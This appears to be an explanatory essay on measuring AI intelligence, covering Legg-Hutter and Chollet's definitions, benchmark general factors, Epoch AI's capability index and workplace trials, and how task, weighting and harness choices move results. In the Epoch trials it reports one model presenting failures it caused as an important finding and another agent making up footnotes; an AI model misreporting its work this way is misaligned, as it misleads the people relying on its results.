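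| | Complexity, machine 1 | Weight, machine 1 | Complexity, machine 2 | Weight, machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment A | 2 | 1/4 | 5 | 1/32 |
| Environment B | 5 | 1/32 | 2 | 1/4 |

One agent gets a reward of 1 in A and 0 in B, another gets the reverse, and the two do equally well everywhere else. With machine 1, the first agent leads by 1/4 − 1/32, or about 0.22. With machine 2, the second leads by the same amount. The agents are the same in both cases, as the systems were when the tester gave more weight to legal drafting.

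Mathematicians have a result called the invariance theorem that might seem to solve this problem. Any reference machine can imitate any other if it first runs a translation program. Switching machines therefore changes the complexity of every environment by at most a constant c, which depends on the length of the translation programs:

|K₁(μ) − K₂(μ)| ≤ c

A constant of 1,000 bits makes hardly any difference to how far a billion-bit file can be compressed. But in Legg and Hutter's formula, complexity is in the exponent, so a difference of c bits multiplies or divides a weight by 2^c. In the example, c is only 3, but A goes from having eight times B's weight to having an eighth of it. If c were 1,000, a single weight could change by a factor with 302 digits. The constant also matters most for environments with short programs, which largely determine the score.

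Legg and Hutter knew that changing the machine could change the ranking, but they expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents as long as the tester chose a simple machine. Hibbard showed that without this restriction, a tester can make almost the whole score depend on one environment. The tester builds a machine on which the one-digit program "1" produces that environment and every other program has to start with a long string of zeros. The favoured environment then gets half of all the possible weight, and with ten or more zeros, all the others together get less than a thousandth. If the tester picks chess, Deep Blue gets almost the highest score possible.

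Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, went further, although Hutter had helped invent the measure. They studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that uses the same kind of weights over environments to always choose the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI exactly, but it has the highest universal intelligence of any agent if it and the measure use the same reference machine.

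Leike and Hutter built a machine that gives great weight to an environment in which an agent never gets any reward again once it breaks a certain rule of behaviour. When AIXI uses this machine, it follows the rule as long as doing so seems likely to bring at least a little reward. It never finds out that the threat of losing all reward is empty, because it would have to break the rule to do so. This is also why the invariance theorem helps less with agents than with prediction. A program that only predicts a sequence is shown the right answer whether or not it guessed correctly, but an agent isn't shown what would have happened if it had acted differently.

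They drew several conclusions about the measure:

- AIXI can score as close as you like to the minimum if it uses a different machine from the measure.
- For any rule of behaviour that a computer can follow, there is a machine that puts its score as close as you like to the maximum. This includes the rule "do nothing".
- If agents have a fixed lifetime, there is a machine that gives every agent the same score.

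"Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" calls Legg-Hutter intelligence "entirely subjective", which is right if any reference machine is allowed. But its proofs use machines designed to skew the scores, so they don't show that two ordinary programming languages would rank real systems very differently.

### Can anyone find a natural machine?

A tester could ban contrived machines, but would first have to define "contrived". In 2010, Markus Müller tried to avoid this problem by comparing the machines with one another. Roughly, a machine would count as natural if other machines could imitate it with short programs, but Leike and Hutter report that the calculation never converges. The tester could instead require short translations to and from some standard machine, but would then have to choose the standard.

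The requirement may also exclude little. A translation of about 10 bits is enough to run ordinary programs on a version of the threatening machine with a tolerance of one in a thousand. The translation in the other direction has to describe the rule of behaviour, but that rule can be very short, such as "do nothing".

Hibbard gave up looking for a neutral weighting. He proposed writing the environments in an ordinary programming language that handles numbers, and limiting how short or long the programs can be so that no single environment dominates. Numbers describe much of the physical world, so these environments would tend to resemble it. This deliberately favours agents suited to our world, which seems reasonable for a test meant for people who live in it.

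*Intelligence via ultrafilters* instead compares agents in pairs, and each environment counts as a vote for the agent that earned more reward in it. This doesn't require a numerical weight for each environment, but when the votes are split, one still has to choose which groups of environments outvote the rest. By the paper's own account, these comparisons are also even harder to compute than Legg and Hutter's score.

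Wolpert argues more generally that preferring short programs doesn't get around the no-free-lunch theorems, because the preference is itself an assumption about which problems are likely. It may well be a good assumption, but the theorems have always allowed some methods to do better than others once we assume that some problems are more likely.

### Tests that a program generates

Universal intelligence can't be used directly as a test, because no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in every case. José Hernández-Orallo had already found a way around this in the late 1990s with the C-Test, which Legg and Hutter describe. It uses a measure of complexity that counts a program's running time as well as its length, which makes it computable. The questions are letter sequences like those in IQ tests, each with a calculated complexity:

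| Complexity | Sequence | Next letter |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | a, d, g, j | m |
| 12 | a, a, z, c, y, e, x | g |

The second sequence interleaves a, z, y, x with a, c, e, g. The tester can calculate how hard a question is without first trying it on people. Each question also has one answer that is much simpler than the alternatives, so a modest change of reference machine is less likely to change which answer is correct. People who took the test got reasonable results, but Legg and Hutter object that it only measures how well they spot patterns. An agent in the real world also has to act, and its actions affect what it sees next.

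In 2010 Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe designed an interactive "anytime" test. A program generates environments and makes them harder when the system does well, and the tester can stop at any point and get a rough score. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), by Shane Legg and Joel Veness, drew on this work to turn the formula into a working test. Legg and Veness sampled random programs from a very simple reference machine as environments. Small changes to the machine made little difference to the results, which is some evidence against the worst fears about contrived machines. But they tried only one basic design and acknowledged that others needed testing.

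Generating tasks with a program stops a tester from picking favourites one by one, but someone still has to choose the generator. Others can at least check that choice by running the same program with another machine and seeing whether the ranking changes.

### Chollet's alternative

Another weakness of generated tasks is that developers can generate them too and give their systems unlimited practice. This concern is central to *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), in which the AI researcher François Chollet argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence because developers can produce it with built-in knowledge or huge amounts of training. OpenAI Five, for example, beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of play. But within days of the public getting access, players who weren't champions found reliable ways to beat it.

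Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. The definition takes account of what the system knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how far the test differs from the training. In simplified notation, the formula is

I = average over tasks of [ω × θ × Σ P_C × GD / (P + E)]

For each task, θ is the level of skill that counts as success, and ω is how much the tester values reaching it. C is a course of training that gets the system to that level, P_C is the probability of that course, and the sum covers all such courses. P is priors, the share of a good solution that the system contained before training. E is experience, the relevant new information the system received during training, relative to the length of the solution. GD is generalisation difficulty, the share of the solution that can't be derived from the starting system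 and a program that performs perfectly in training.

For example, suppose two systems always reach the required skill on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.6, and both start with priors of 0.1. The first needs experience of 0.3, so its ratio is 0.6 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 1.5. The second has to see the same information repeatedly, so its experience is 1.1 and its ratio is 0.6 / (0.1 + 1.1) = 0.5. The two are equally skilled, but the first counts as three times as intelligent on this task.

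Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because they are based on Kolmogorov complexity, and Chollet's formula also assumes a fixed reference machine. The formula is more useful as a guide to designing tests than for exact calculation. Chollet doesn't claim that it is neutral. He calls the task values a "subjective frame of reference" and rejects Legg and Hutter's single scale for all possible minds in favour of tasks that matter to people.

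The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) puts these ideas into practice. Each task shows a few pairs of grids made of coloured squares. The test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In an invented example, the rule might be that every coloured shape drops until it hits the bottom edge or another shape. Different tasks have different rules, and developers don't see the tasks used for the final evaluation, so memorising answers to old tasks shouldn't help much.

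To make the test fair to both people and machines, Chollet wanted it to require only the knowledge that people are born with. The list comes from a theory in developmental psychology called Core Knowledge:

- Objects hold together, persist over time and affect one another by contact.
- Some objects are agents that pursue goals.
- Small numbers can be compared, added and subtracted.
- Space has distances, directions, and insides and outsides.

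The tasks aren't supposed to depend on language, learned symbols such as arrows, or familiar things such as cats. In the example with falling shapes, a person needs to see each group of squares as an object and expect it to stop when it touches another. ARC-AGI-3, a later version, replaces the grids with unfamiliar game worlds.

### What a tester still has to choose

Chollet's approach leaves open which prior knowledge to allow, and he accepts that psychologists haven't settled exactly what people are born with. The approach is also hard to apply to current AI systems. *On the Measure of Intelligence* states that systems with more extensive priors than the test assumes should not take it. A language model trained on much of the internet starts the test with far more than Core Knowledge. If the tester counts that training as priors or experience, the model's efficiency may be tiny. If the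 tester ignores it and reports only the percentage of puzzles solved, the score is a measure of skill again. Adults also bring more than innate knowledge to the test, since many have spent years on puzzles and video games.

The tester also has to choose the scope of the tasks. Flat grids suit people, who are good at fitting shapes together in two dimensions, worse in three and effectively helpless in four. As another example of human specialisation, Chollet notes that people shown a small map of towns can quickly find a nearly optimal short route that visits them all. Asked for the longest route, they do worse than a program that goes to the farthest remaining town each time. A test made up of longest-route puzzles would make people look much less intelligent, and we can't show by mathematics alone that it would be the wrong test.

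Even the decision to measure learning instead of skill is open to dispute. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's definition, doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion of intelligence" reduces to efficiency in acquiring skills, though it accepts that such efficiency is one sign of intelligence. Chollet didn't present his definition as the only correct one. Under his formula, a system that can do a task before any training scores very low on it. That makes sense for a researcher who wants to know how the system will cope with something new, but a hospital that needs a diagnosis today would rather have the system that already knows medicine.

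## Do economic and cognitive scores agree?

Most adults who take an intelligence test also have a job and an income, so psychologists can check whether people who do well on tests also do well at work. On average they do, but the correlation is much weaker than that between two good intelligence tests.

### Test scores and job performance

The best-known estimate comes from Frank Schmidt and John Hunter, who in 1998 reviewed 85 years of research on hiring. They put the correlation between general mental ability and job performance at 0.51 for jobs of medium complexity, 0.58 for professional and managerial jobs, and 0.23 for the least skilled jobs. Most of this research measured performance by supervisors' ratings.

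These figures are higher than the correlations researchers actually observed, because Schmidt and Hunter corrected for two problems. Supervisors' ratings contain a lot of error, which hides part of any relationship. Employers also don't hire everyone who applies. If a company turns away people with low scores, its employees differ less in ability than the applicants did, so ability explains less of the difference in how well they work. Psychologists call this restriction of range, and a common correction is

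ρ = ur / √(1 + r²(u² − 1))

Here r is the correlation among employees, and u is the standard deviation of test scores among applicants divided by the standard deviation among employees. Suppose r is 0.30, and the standard deviation is 15 points among applicants and 10 among employees. Then u is 1.5, and the corrected correlation is 0.43.

In 2022, Paul Sackett and three co-authors argued that earlier reviewers had used this correction where it wasn't appropriate. In most of the studies, researchers had tested current employees who were hired by other means. Sackett and colleagues argued that such employees' scores usually vary almost as much as applicants' scores, so u is close to 1 and the correction should change little. Their own estimate for cognitive ability was 0.31.

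In-Sue Oh, Huy Le and Philip Roth replied in 2023 that current employees can be a restricted group too. An employer who chooses people by interview and qualifications will often pick those who would have done well on the test, and some of the worst performers leave. Without a correction, the estimate would be too low. The right correction depends on how each company hired its staff, which old studies often didn't record. Sackett and other colleagues later analyzed only studies from this century and got an even lower figure, about 0.22.

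A correlation of about 0.3 between test scores and job performance tells you very little about how well an individual will do. If both follow a normal distribution and their correlation is r, the chance that the higher scorer of two random people is also the better worker is ½ + arcsin(r)/π. The table gives this chance for three correlations, and the chance that someone with an IQ of 115 (the average is 100) performs below average.

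| Correlation | Share of variance explained | Higher scorer is the better worker | Person with an IQ of 115 is below average at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 26% | 67% | 28% |
| 0.31 | 10% | 60% | 37% |
| 0.20 | 4% | 56% | 42% |

An employer with many vacancies can still benefit from the test, even though it can easily be wrong about any one applicant. At a correlation of 0.31, a company that hired the top fifth of applicants by test score would get workers who were, on average, 0.43 standard deviations better than applicants chosen at random.

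### Test scores and income

Income has an even weaker link with test scores. In a 2007 meta-analysis of studies that followed people over time, Tarmo Strenze found that intelligence correlated at 0.56 with education, 0.43 with occupational status and 0.20 with income. Parents' social position predicted income nearly as well as intelligence did.

The link between pay and cognitive scores may disappear among the highest earners. Marc Keuschnigg, Arnout van de Rijt and Thijs Bol (2023) compared the wages of about 59,000 Swedish men with their earlier scores on a cognitive test for military service. Average scores rose with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them in pay. The sample was male and came from one country, so the result might not hold for women or in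 other countries.

A measure that weights tasks by wages would give an hour of work at €180,000 a year three times the weight of an hour at €60,000, even though the Swedish men who earned those wages scored about the same on the cognitive test.

### A general factor among AI models

Researchers have also analyzed AI models' benchmark scores the way they analyze people's scores on a battery of tests. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac studied 591 models on 12 benchmarks in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023). Their general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on 10 benchmarks. Krakauer's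 *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports the highest figure, 90%, for 19 models with complete scores on five benchmarks. In people, the general factor usually accounts for around half of the variance.

Krakauer used principal component analysis, which looks for the weighted sum of scores that captures as much as possible of the difference between models. If n benchmarks all correlate with one another at r, the first component's share of the variance is

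(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The share therefore mostly reflects the average correlation, though it is also somewhat higher with fewer benchmarks. Krakauer split the models into periods by release date and repeated the analysis with four benchmarks. Putting the average correlations into the formula gives nearly the same shares, except in the last period, when the correlations were less even.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share from the formula | Share Krakauer found |
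|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 93% | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 57% | 64% |

Krakauer links the fall to 64% with the arrival of models that specialise in reasoning. That is plausible, but the last group has only four models. Nearly solved benchmarks could also produce such a fall, because when every model scores close to 100%, the remaining differences are mostly noise.

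Researchers agree less about the remaining factors. Ilić and Gignac found a factor that combined knowledge with reading and writing. Krakauer's second component, which explains about 7% of the variance, separates school arithmetic and short programming problems from harder mathematics and science. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) analysed 29 models and found three factors: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling (predicting text).

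Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that the main component accounted for about half the variance in benchmark scores. The second component was only borderline significant. Models that scored high on it were good at working as agents but bad at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so the second component probably reflects what Anthropic chose to work on more than how thinking is organised.

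The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the conflicting results partly to the choice of tests. Psychologists spent decades assembling sets of tests that cover most aspects of human intelligence, but AI may need a different range of tests, just as children need different tests from adults.

### Why the factor is weaker evidence in machines

AI models are much less independent of one another than the people in a psychologist's sample. Krakauer points out that developers train them on overlapping internet text, optimise them for well-known benchmarks, and build new models to improve on earlier ones. If every developer works on mathematics, programming and science at once, scores in all three will rise together even if the skills have nothing in common.

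Release dates alone can create a dominant factor. Suppose ten benchmarks measure ten unrelated skills. Among models from the same year, scores on each benchmark have a standard deviation of 5 points, and scores on different benchmarks are uncorrelated. Each year, developers raise the average score on every benchmark by 10 points. If a tester pools equal numbers of models from five consecutive years, each benchmark has a variance of 25 within years and 200 between years, so any two benchmarks correlate at 200/225, or 0.89. The first component then accounts for 90% of the variance, as it did in Krakauer's five-benchmark battery, even though no general ability links the skills. Psychologists avoid this mistake by comparing children with others of the same age.

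The median rank correlation between the benchmarks in Epoch AI's data is 0.73, but Epoch acknowledges that some of them cover models released years apart, which can raise the correlation. METR's time-horizon results, for example, run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would rank Claude Opus 4.5 above GPT-2 XL.

*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible worlds that would produce similar scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on very different tasks, so improving it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers improve each one because customers want them all. Epoch AI considers the Claude factor slight evidence for the contingent world. A better test would be to give models an unusual task that no developer had trained for and see whether scores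 on it still followed the general factor. But outsiders rarely know what a model was trained on, so they can't easily tell which tasks are unusual for it.

Ilić and Gignac also cautioned that "achievement" might describe their factor better than "intelligence", because the scores mostly resembled crystallised ability, or learned knowledge. In people, school tests and cognitive tests have similar general factors, so the distinction changes rankings only modestly, but nobody has shown that the same holds for models.

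### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI uses the dominant factor to place models on a single scale. Its *Epoch Capabilities Index* compares this scale to an IQ test, because the scale is meant to capture a broad ability that helps with many tasks. Its *Overview* puts the number of benchmarks at 41. The index isn't a purely cognitive measure, however, because Epoch AI prefers benchmarks that are economically valuable as well as diverse, widely used and not yet solved.

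A simple average wouldn't work, because no model has taken every benchmark and some benchmarks are much harder than others. The method, from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), resembles one that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of a model on a benchmark as

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. All three are estimated together from the scores, without data on release dates or computing power.

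Suppose α is 0.1 for both an easy benchmark and a hard one. Model X scores 50% on the easy benchmark and 27% on the hard one, so the hard one is 10 points more difficult. Model Y takes only the hard benchmark and scores 50%. Y is therefore 10 points more capable than X and should score about 73% on the easy benchmark. This chain of comparisons lets Epoch AI rank models from different years, but it works only if one kind of capability explains scores on both benchmarks.

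The numbers have no natural zero or maximum. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and places every other model relative to those two. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 reached a record 174 in November 2026, five points above the previous high, set by GPT-6 Astra. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 170 and a slope of 0.1, those five points would raise the expected score from 48% to 60%. On a benchmark with the same slope but a difficulty of 140, they would raise it from 95% to 97%.

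Developers can still inflate a model's position by training for the benchmarks or publishing only their best results. Epoch AI reduces the bias from selective reporting by running some tests itself and using independent leaderboards.

### Testing the models on Epoch's own work

Epoch AI has also tested the leading models on its employees' work. *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes the first three tasks, which its researcher Anson Ho began testing in February 2026. The models had to rebuild an interactive website for an economic model with more than forty parameters, write an article from survey data, and copy a finished article from Google Docs to two websites. They failed all three. The website ran but gave wrong predictions, and the article still had so many small errors after about forty comments from Ho that rewriting it seemed easier. Copying the article, which Ho calls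 boring grunt work, went worst, with one agent transferring the main text and then making up the footnotes.

Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the larger October test, which had 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Six models each got a workspace, a Google account and about as much background information as a new employee would get. They had one attempt at each task, without human help. People graded the results by hand, according to *Kelly Hong*, Epoch AI's profile of the researcher who led the work.

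Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%, meaning their work met 65% of the requirements Epoch AI would judge an employee on. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) warns that this doesn't mean AI can do 65% of the work. An employee who handed in any of the results would have had to revise or redo it. The requirements the models met may also have been the easier ones.

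In one task, Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other AI models. It limited their text so tightly that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then reported those failures as an important finding about the models. In another task, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite seeing many examples of Epoch AI's style, while a human designer made a clean one.

On 17 November Epoch AI published another round with six models, including the two at the top of the index. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met the employee standard.

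Eleven tasks from one small organisation can't support a precise estimate. Even if they were a random sample of Epoch AI's work, failing all 11 would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 24%, at 95% confidence. The sample also wasn't random. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. With about a dozen tasks, keeping one that a model can do could raise the model's average by around three points. Dropping it makes sense for tracking what AI still can't do, but it understates how much of the work AI can do.

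### Why the best models still fail

A model can set a record on the index and still fail at Epoch AI. The index ranks models against one another and has no mark for "as good as an employee", so even the best model could be well short of that standard. It is harder to explain why models that do so well on difficult benchmarks fail at fairly ordinary office work.

Benchmark tasks tend to be self-contained. Ho argues that testers choose clean tasks with a clear end because they need to run them quickly and often, and that this is why even a realistic benchmark such as GDPval is a poor guide to automation. The October results fit this explanation, since the models did better at well-defined coding and data analysis than at work that needed judgement. But missing background can't be the whole explanation, because the models had about as much background as a new employee.

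Automatic grading also makes models look more useful than they are. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), AI agents attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects. Their code often worked but was unusable without changes because of poor tests, formatting or general quality. A program that checks only whether the code works would miss those faults. The agents dated from early 2025, so the result is better evidence about automatic grading than about current models.

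Training for the benchmarks probably contributes too, but some evidence suggests it isn't the main cause. Epoch AI tested models on *Slay the Spire*, a strategy game nearly ten years old, and on its 2026 sequel. GPT-6 Astra won 17% of runs at the original's hardest setting and 35% at the sequel's. The sequel's hardest setting is easier, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but Astra clearly didn't need years of published writing about the game to win.

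The most convincing explanation for the failures is that one bad part can ruin a whole piece of work. Astra did much of its pilot experiment correctly, but a wrong setting made the main finding worthless. Suppose a task has ten requirements, and a model has the same independent chance of meeting each one.

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all ten |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1% |
| 80% | 11% |
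| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

A model that improves from 65% to 80% on the rubric scores much better but still rarely finishes a task. An improvement from 90% to 99% is smaller but matters far more to an employer. A model that fails one requirement is probably more likely to fail others, so its actual chance of meeting all ten would be higher than in the table. The pattern would still be similar, and it could explain why benchmark scores rise for years before employers hand over whole tasks.

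*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) describes a similar unevenness. Mollick, who writes about using AI at work, tried Fable 5.2 before its release and called it "almost" AGI for intellectual work on a computer. But Mollick found that it still fell well behind people in important parts of many tasks, in ways that were harder to describe than the simple errors and invented facts of earlier models.

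Whole jobs add another difficulty, because the hardest part of a job can change as models improve. In Ho's example of Epoch AI's podcast, if a model learned to prepare better questions than the staff do, the hard part would become asking good follow-up questions during the conversation. A system could therefore pass every task in today's set of tests and still leave the employee with work to do.

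### What would count as agreement?

Economic and cognitive scores could rank models in the same order but still differ on how close any of them is to replacing people. The rankings already match to some extent. Fable 5.2 is five points ahead of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 on the index, and it also completed about twice as many projects on the Remote Labor Index, where the other two tied. Results on Epoch AI's own tasks fit less well. Bogaart and colleagues give a 99% probability that Astra is more capable than Fable 5.1, yet the two were roughly level on those tasks in October.

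Neither comparison includes enough models to show whether economic and cognitive scores agree. With six models, even a correlation of 0.8 between index scores and work scores wouldn't be statistically significant by the usual standard, while a correlation of 0.4 would be significant with 30 models.

Restriction of range affects models as well as employees. Suppose capability and work scores correlate at 0.9 across many generations of models, and the capability scores have a standard deviation of 15 points. Among leading models with a standard deviation of only 3 points, the same relationship would give a correlation of about 0.38. A tester could therefore report strong or weak agreement just by choosing which models to include. The fairest comparison would use many models released within a few months of one another, and the tester would report how much their scores varied.

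Near-perfect agreement would be an unreasonable standard. Even in people, the highest estimates of the correlation between intelligence test scores and job performance are not much above 0.5, so a correlation of 0.5 among similar models would be respectable.

Economic and cognitive measures can agree about level only if each has a human standard. *A Definition of AGI* uses an educated adult as its standard for cognitive abilities, and Epoch AI uses an employee as the standard for its own work. If the two measures agreed, systems that matched an educated adult in all ten cognitive domains would also meet the employee standard on most tasks, and systems with serious gaps would not. If a system did most paid work well without lasting memory, that would show that the cognitive battery tests something employers don't need. The battery would also be missing something important to employers if a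 system got full marks on it but kept handing in unusable work.

Epoch AI could also test the link by using a new model's index score to predict, before grading the model's work, what share of the requirements it will meet and how many tasks it will finish. If those predictions were no more accurate than assuming that the new model would do as well as the last one, the index would be of little use to an employer, even if it summarised the benchmarks well.

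## How far can the choice of tasks move a result?

Suppose a tester gives 20 tasks to two equally able systems, A and B. Their scores on each task differ only by chance, and the differences follow a normal distribution with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 10 points. If the tester publishes only the 10 tasks that favour A most, A will lead by nearly 8 points on average. The table shows the effect of milder and stricter selection.

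| Tasks kept, out of 20 | A's average lead |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0 |
| 19 | 1.0 |
| 18 | 1.8 |
| 15 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 7.7 |
| 5 | 12.1 |

Even if A were really 5 points worse than B, it would win by almost 3 points on the ten selected tasks. Starting with more tasks doesn't help. If the tester kept the best 100 out of 200, A would lead by 8 points, whereas on 100 random tasks the lead would rarely be more than 2. An ordinary significance test on the ten published tasks wouldn't reveal the selection either, because A's lead would typically be nearly four times its standard error.

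If the differences are due only to chance, A's lead will disappear when somebody reruns the same ten tasks. But AI systems have uneven abilities, so many of the differences between them are real. A real lead will reappear in every rerun, although it applies only to the kinds of task the tester kept.

Cherry-picking means choosing tasks, weights or test conditions in a way that favours a result, whether on purpose or not. For example, a tester might look at the results, sincerely decide that two of the tasks B won were badly written, and remove them. But if the tester doesn't look as hard for faults in the tasks A won, A still gains about 2 points.

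### Choosing and dropping tasks

Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021), in *The Benchmark Lottery*, measured the effect on real language models. They took the scores of 55 models on the eight tasks of SuperGLUE, then a popular test of language understanding, and ranked the models again for different subsets of the tasks. Across the 70 possible subsets of four tasks, six different models came first, and there were almost 60 different versions of the top three. Many of the models were variations on one design, so their scores were probably close, which makes a ranking easier to change.

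A random subset of tasks usually distorts the results less. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) found that rankings from random subsets mostly agreed quite well with the full results. But in the worst case, on the scientific programming benchmark SciCode, the rank correlation with the full results was −0.19, so the subset was useless for ranking the agents.

Epoch AI publishes versions of its capabilities index for single fields, such as mathematics or software engineering. *Domain-specific ECI* explains that each version keeps the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimates only the models' capabilities, using their scores in that field. In its example, a model with a general score of 155 and a mathematics score of 160 does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a typical model with a general score of 160.

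Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that Anthropic's models scored higher in software engineering than on the general index and lower in mathematics, though the mathematics gap was within a point for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Adding several programming benchmarks to the general index would probably raise Claude models' scores on it, and adding mathematics benchmarks would probably lower them.

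The choice of test also changes which of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 scores higher. The results table on OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, shows Astra ahead by 9.8 points on FrontierMath Tier 4 and by 0.9 on the programming benchmark FrontierCode 1.1 Extended, but behind by 7.8 on Humanity's Last Exam.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, changed the tests in its Intelligence Index twice in the week after Astra's release. The table combines the scores OpenAI published for version 4.1.1 of the index with Artificial Analysis's results for the next two versions.

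| Index version | Main changes | Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra against Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1.1 | | 0.3 points | 4.5 points behind |
| 4.2 | Removed a science test, added two tests of office work | 4 points | Behind |
| 4.3 | Harder command-line test, new test of business software | 6 points | Level |

Astra was also behind two other Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, on version 4.1.1, but ahead of both on version 4.3. The new tests therefore reordered the leading models, and Astra's improvement on its predecessor went from tiny to clear.

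Artificial Analysis (2026) had good reasons for the changes. The science test, GPQA Diamond, had become too easy to separate the best models, and all six models in OpenAI's table scored between 92% and 96% on it. The company also wanted more private questions, and it had been working on a new version for months. Some updates barely affect the order of the models. In August, Artificial Analysis reported that version 4.1.1, which mainly improved the grading, had left the rankings largely the same. But the version can decide which model is first, so a result quoted from "the Intelligence Index" is incomplete without a version number.

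### Choosing weights

According to Artificial Analysis, Astra and Fable 5.1 both scored 53 on version 4.3. Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work on a computer's command line, had 10% of the weight, and Astra won it by 59.1% to 52.0%. If the tie was exact, Fable 5.1 must have led by an average of about 0.79 points on the rest of the index. Let w be the weight of Terminal-Bench, and suppose the other tests share the remaining weight in the same proportions as before. Then

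Astra's lead = 7.1w − 0.79(1 − w)

Fable 5.1 and Astra tie when Terminal-Bench counts for 10% of the total, although the published totals are rounded and the tie may not be exact. Fable 5.1 wins by 0.8 points if the tester removes Terminal-Bench, and Astra wins by 0.8 points if the tester doubles Terminal-Bench's weight to 20%. The tester could easily defend either choice.

The effect is small here because the two models have similar totals on the rest of the index. Weights can matter much more for a system with very uneven abilities, as GPT-5's gain from the office weights showed.

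### Choosing the test conditions

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses, which are the software that connects a model to a test. The standard harness carried forward only the notes Astra wrote. The other, the provider adapter, also preserved Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed the record of the game when it grew too long. The table shows the scores at each reasoning effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons before it acts.

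| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness and maximum effort. The best adapter run also cost less, about $19,000 instead of $26,000.

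OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described the problem in July. The official harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every move, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the record instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

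Two good arguments support the adapter. A person playing these games doesn't forget their plan after every move, and OpenAI's customers use its models with the better memory. The argument for the standard harness is that it gives every developer's model the same simple interface, which makes the results easier to compare. ARC Prize now reports both results, which seems right because they measure different things.

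Scores from the two harnesses are not comparable. OpenAI's launch page listed Astra's 99.9% next to 7.8% for Sol, with a footnote about Astra's harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that Sol's 7.8% came from the standard harness, and admitted that The Next Web had repeated the comparison without the caveat. When both models use the standard harness, Astra's lead is 55 points instead of 92, which is still a very large improvement.

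Test conditions also differ without anyone pointing it out. OpenAI's Astra led Fable 5.1 by 7.1 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0 when Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, ran the test, but by only 2.1 points in OpenAI's own table.

### Publishing only the best result

On the website Chatbot Arena, users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, and a statistical model turns the votes into a score for each AI model. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies could test many versions of a model there privately and publish only the best score. The researchers counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to the release of Llama 4.

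To see what a company could gain, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them on the leaderboard. On the usual scale for such scores, a model with a 17-point lead wins about 52% of the votes, so a negligible difference in quality can move a model several places. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

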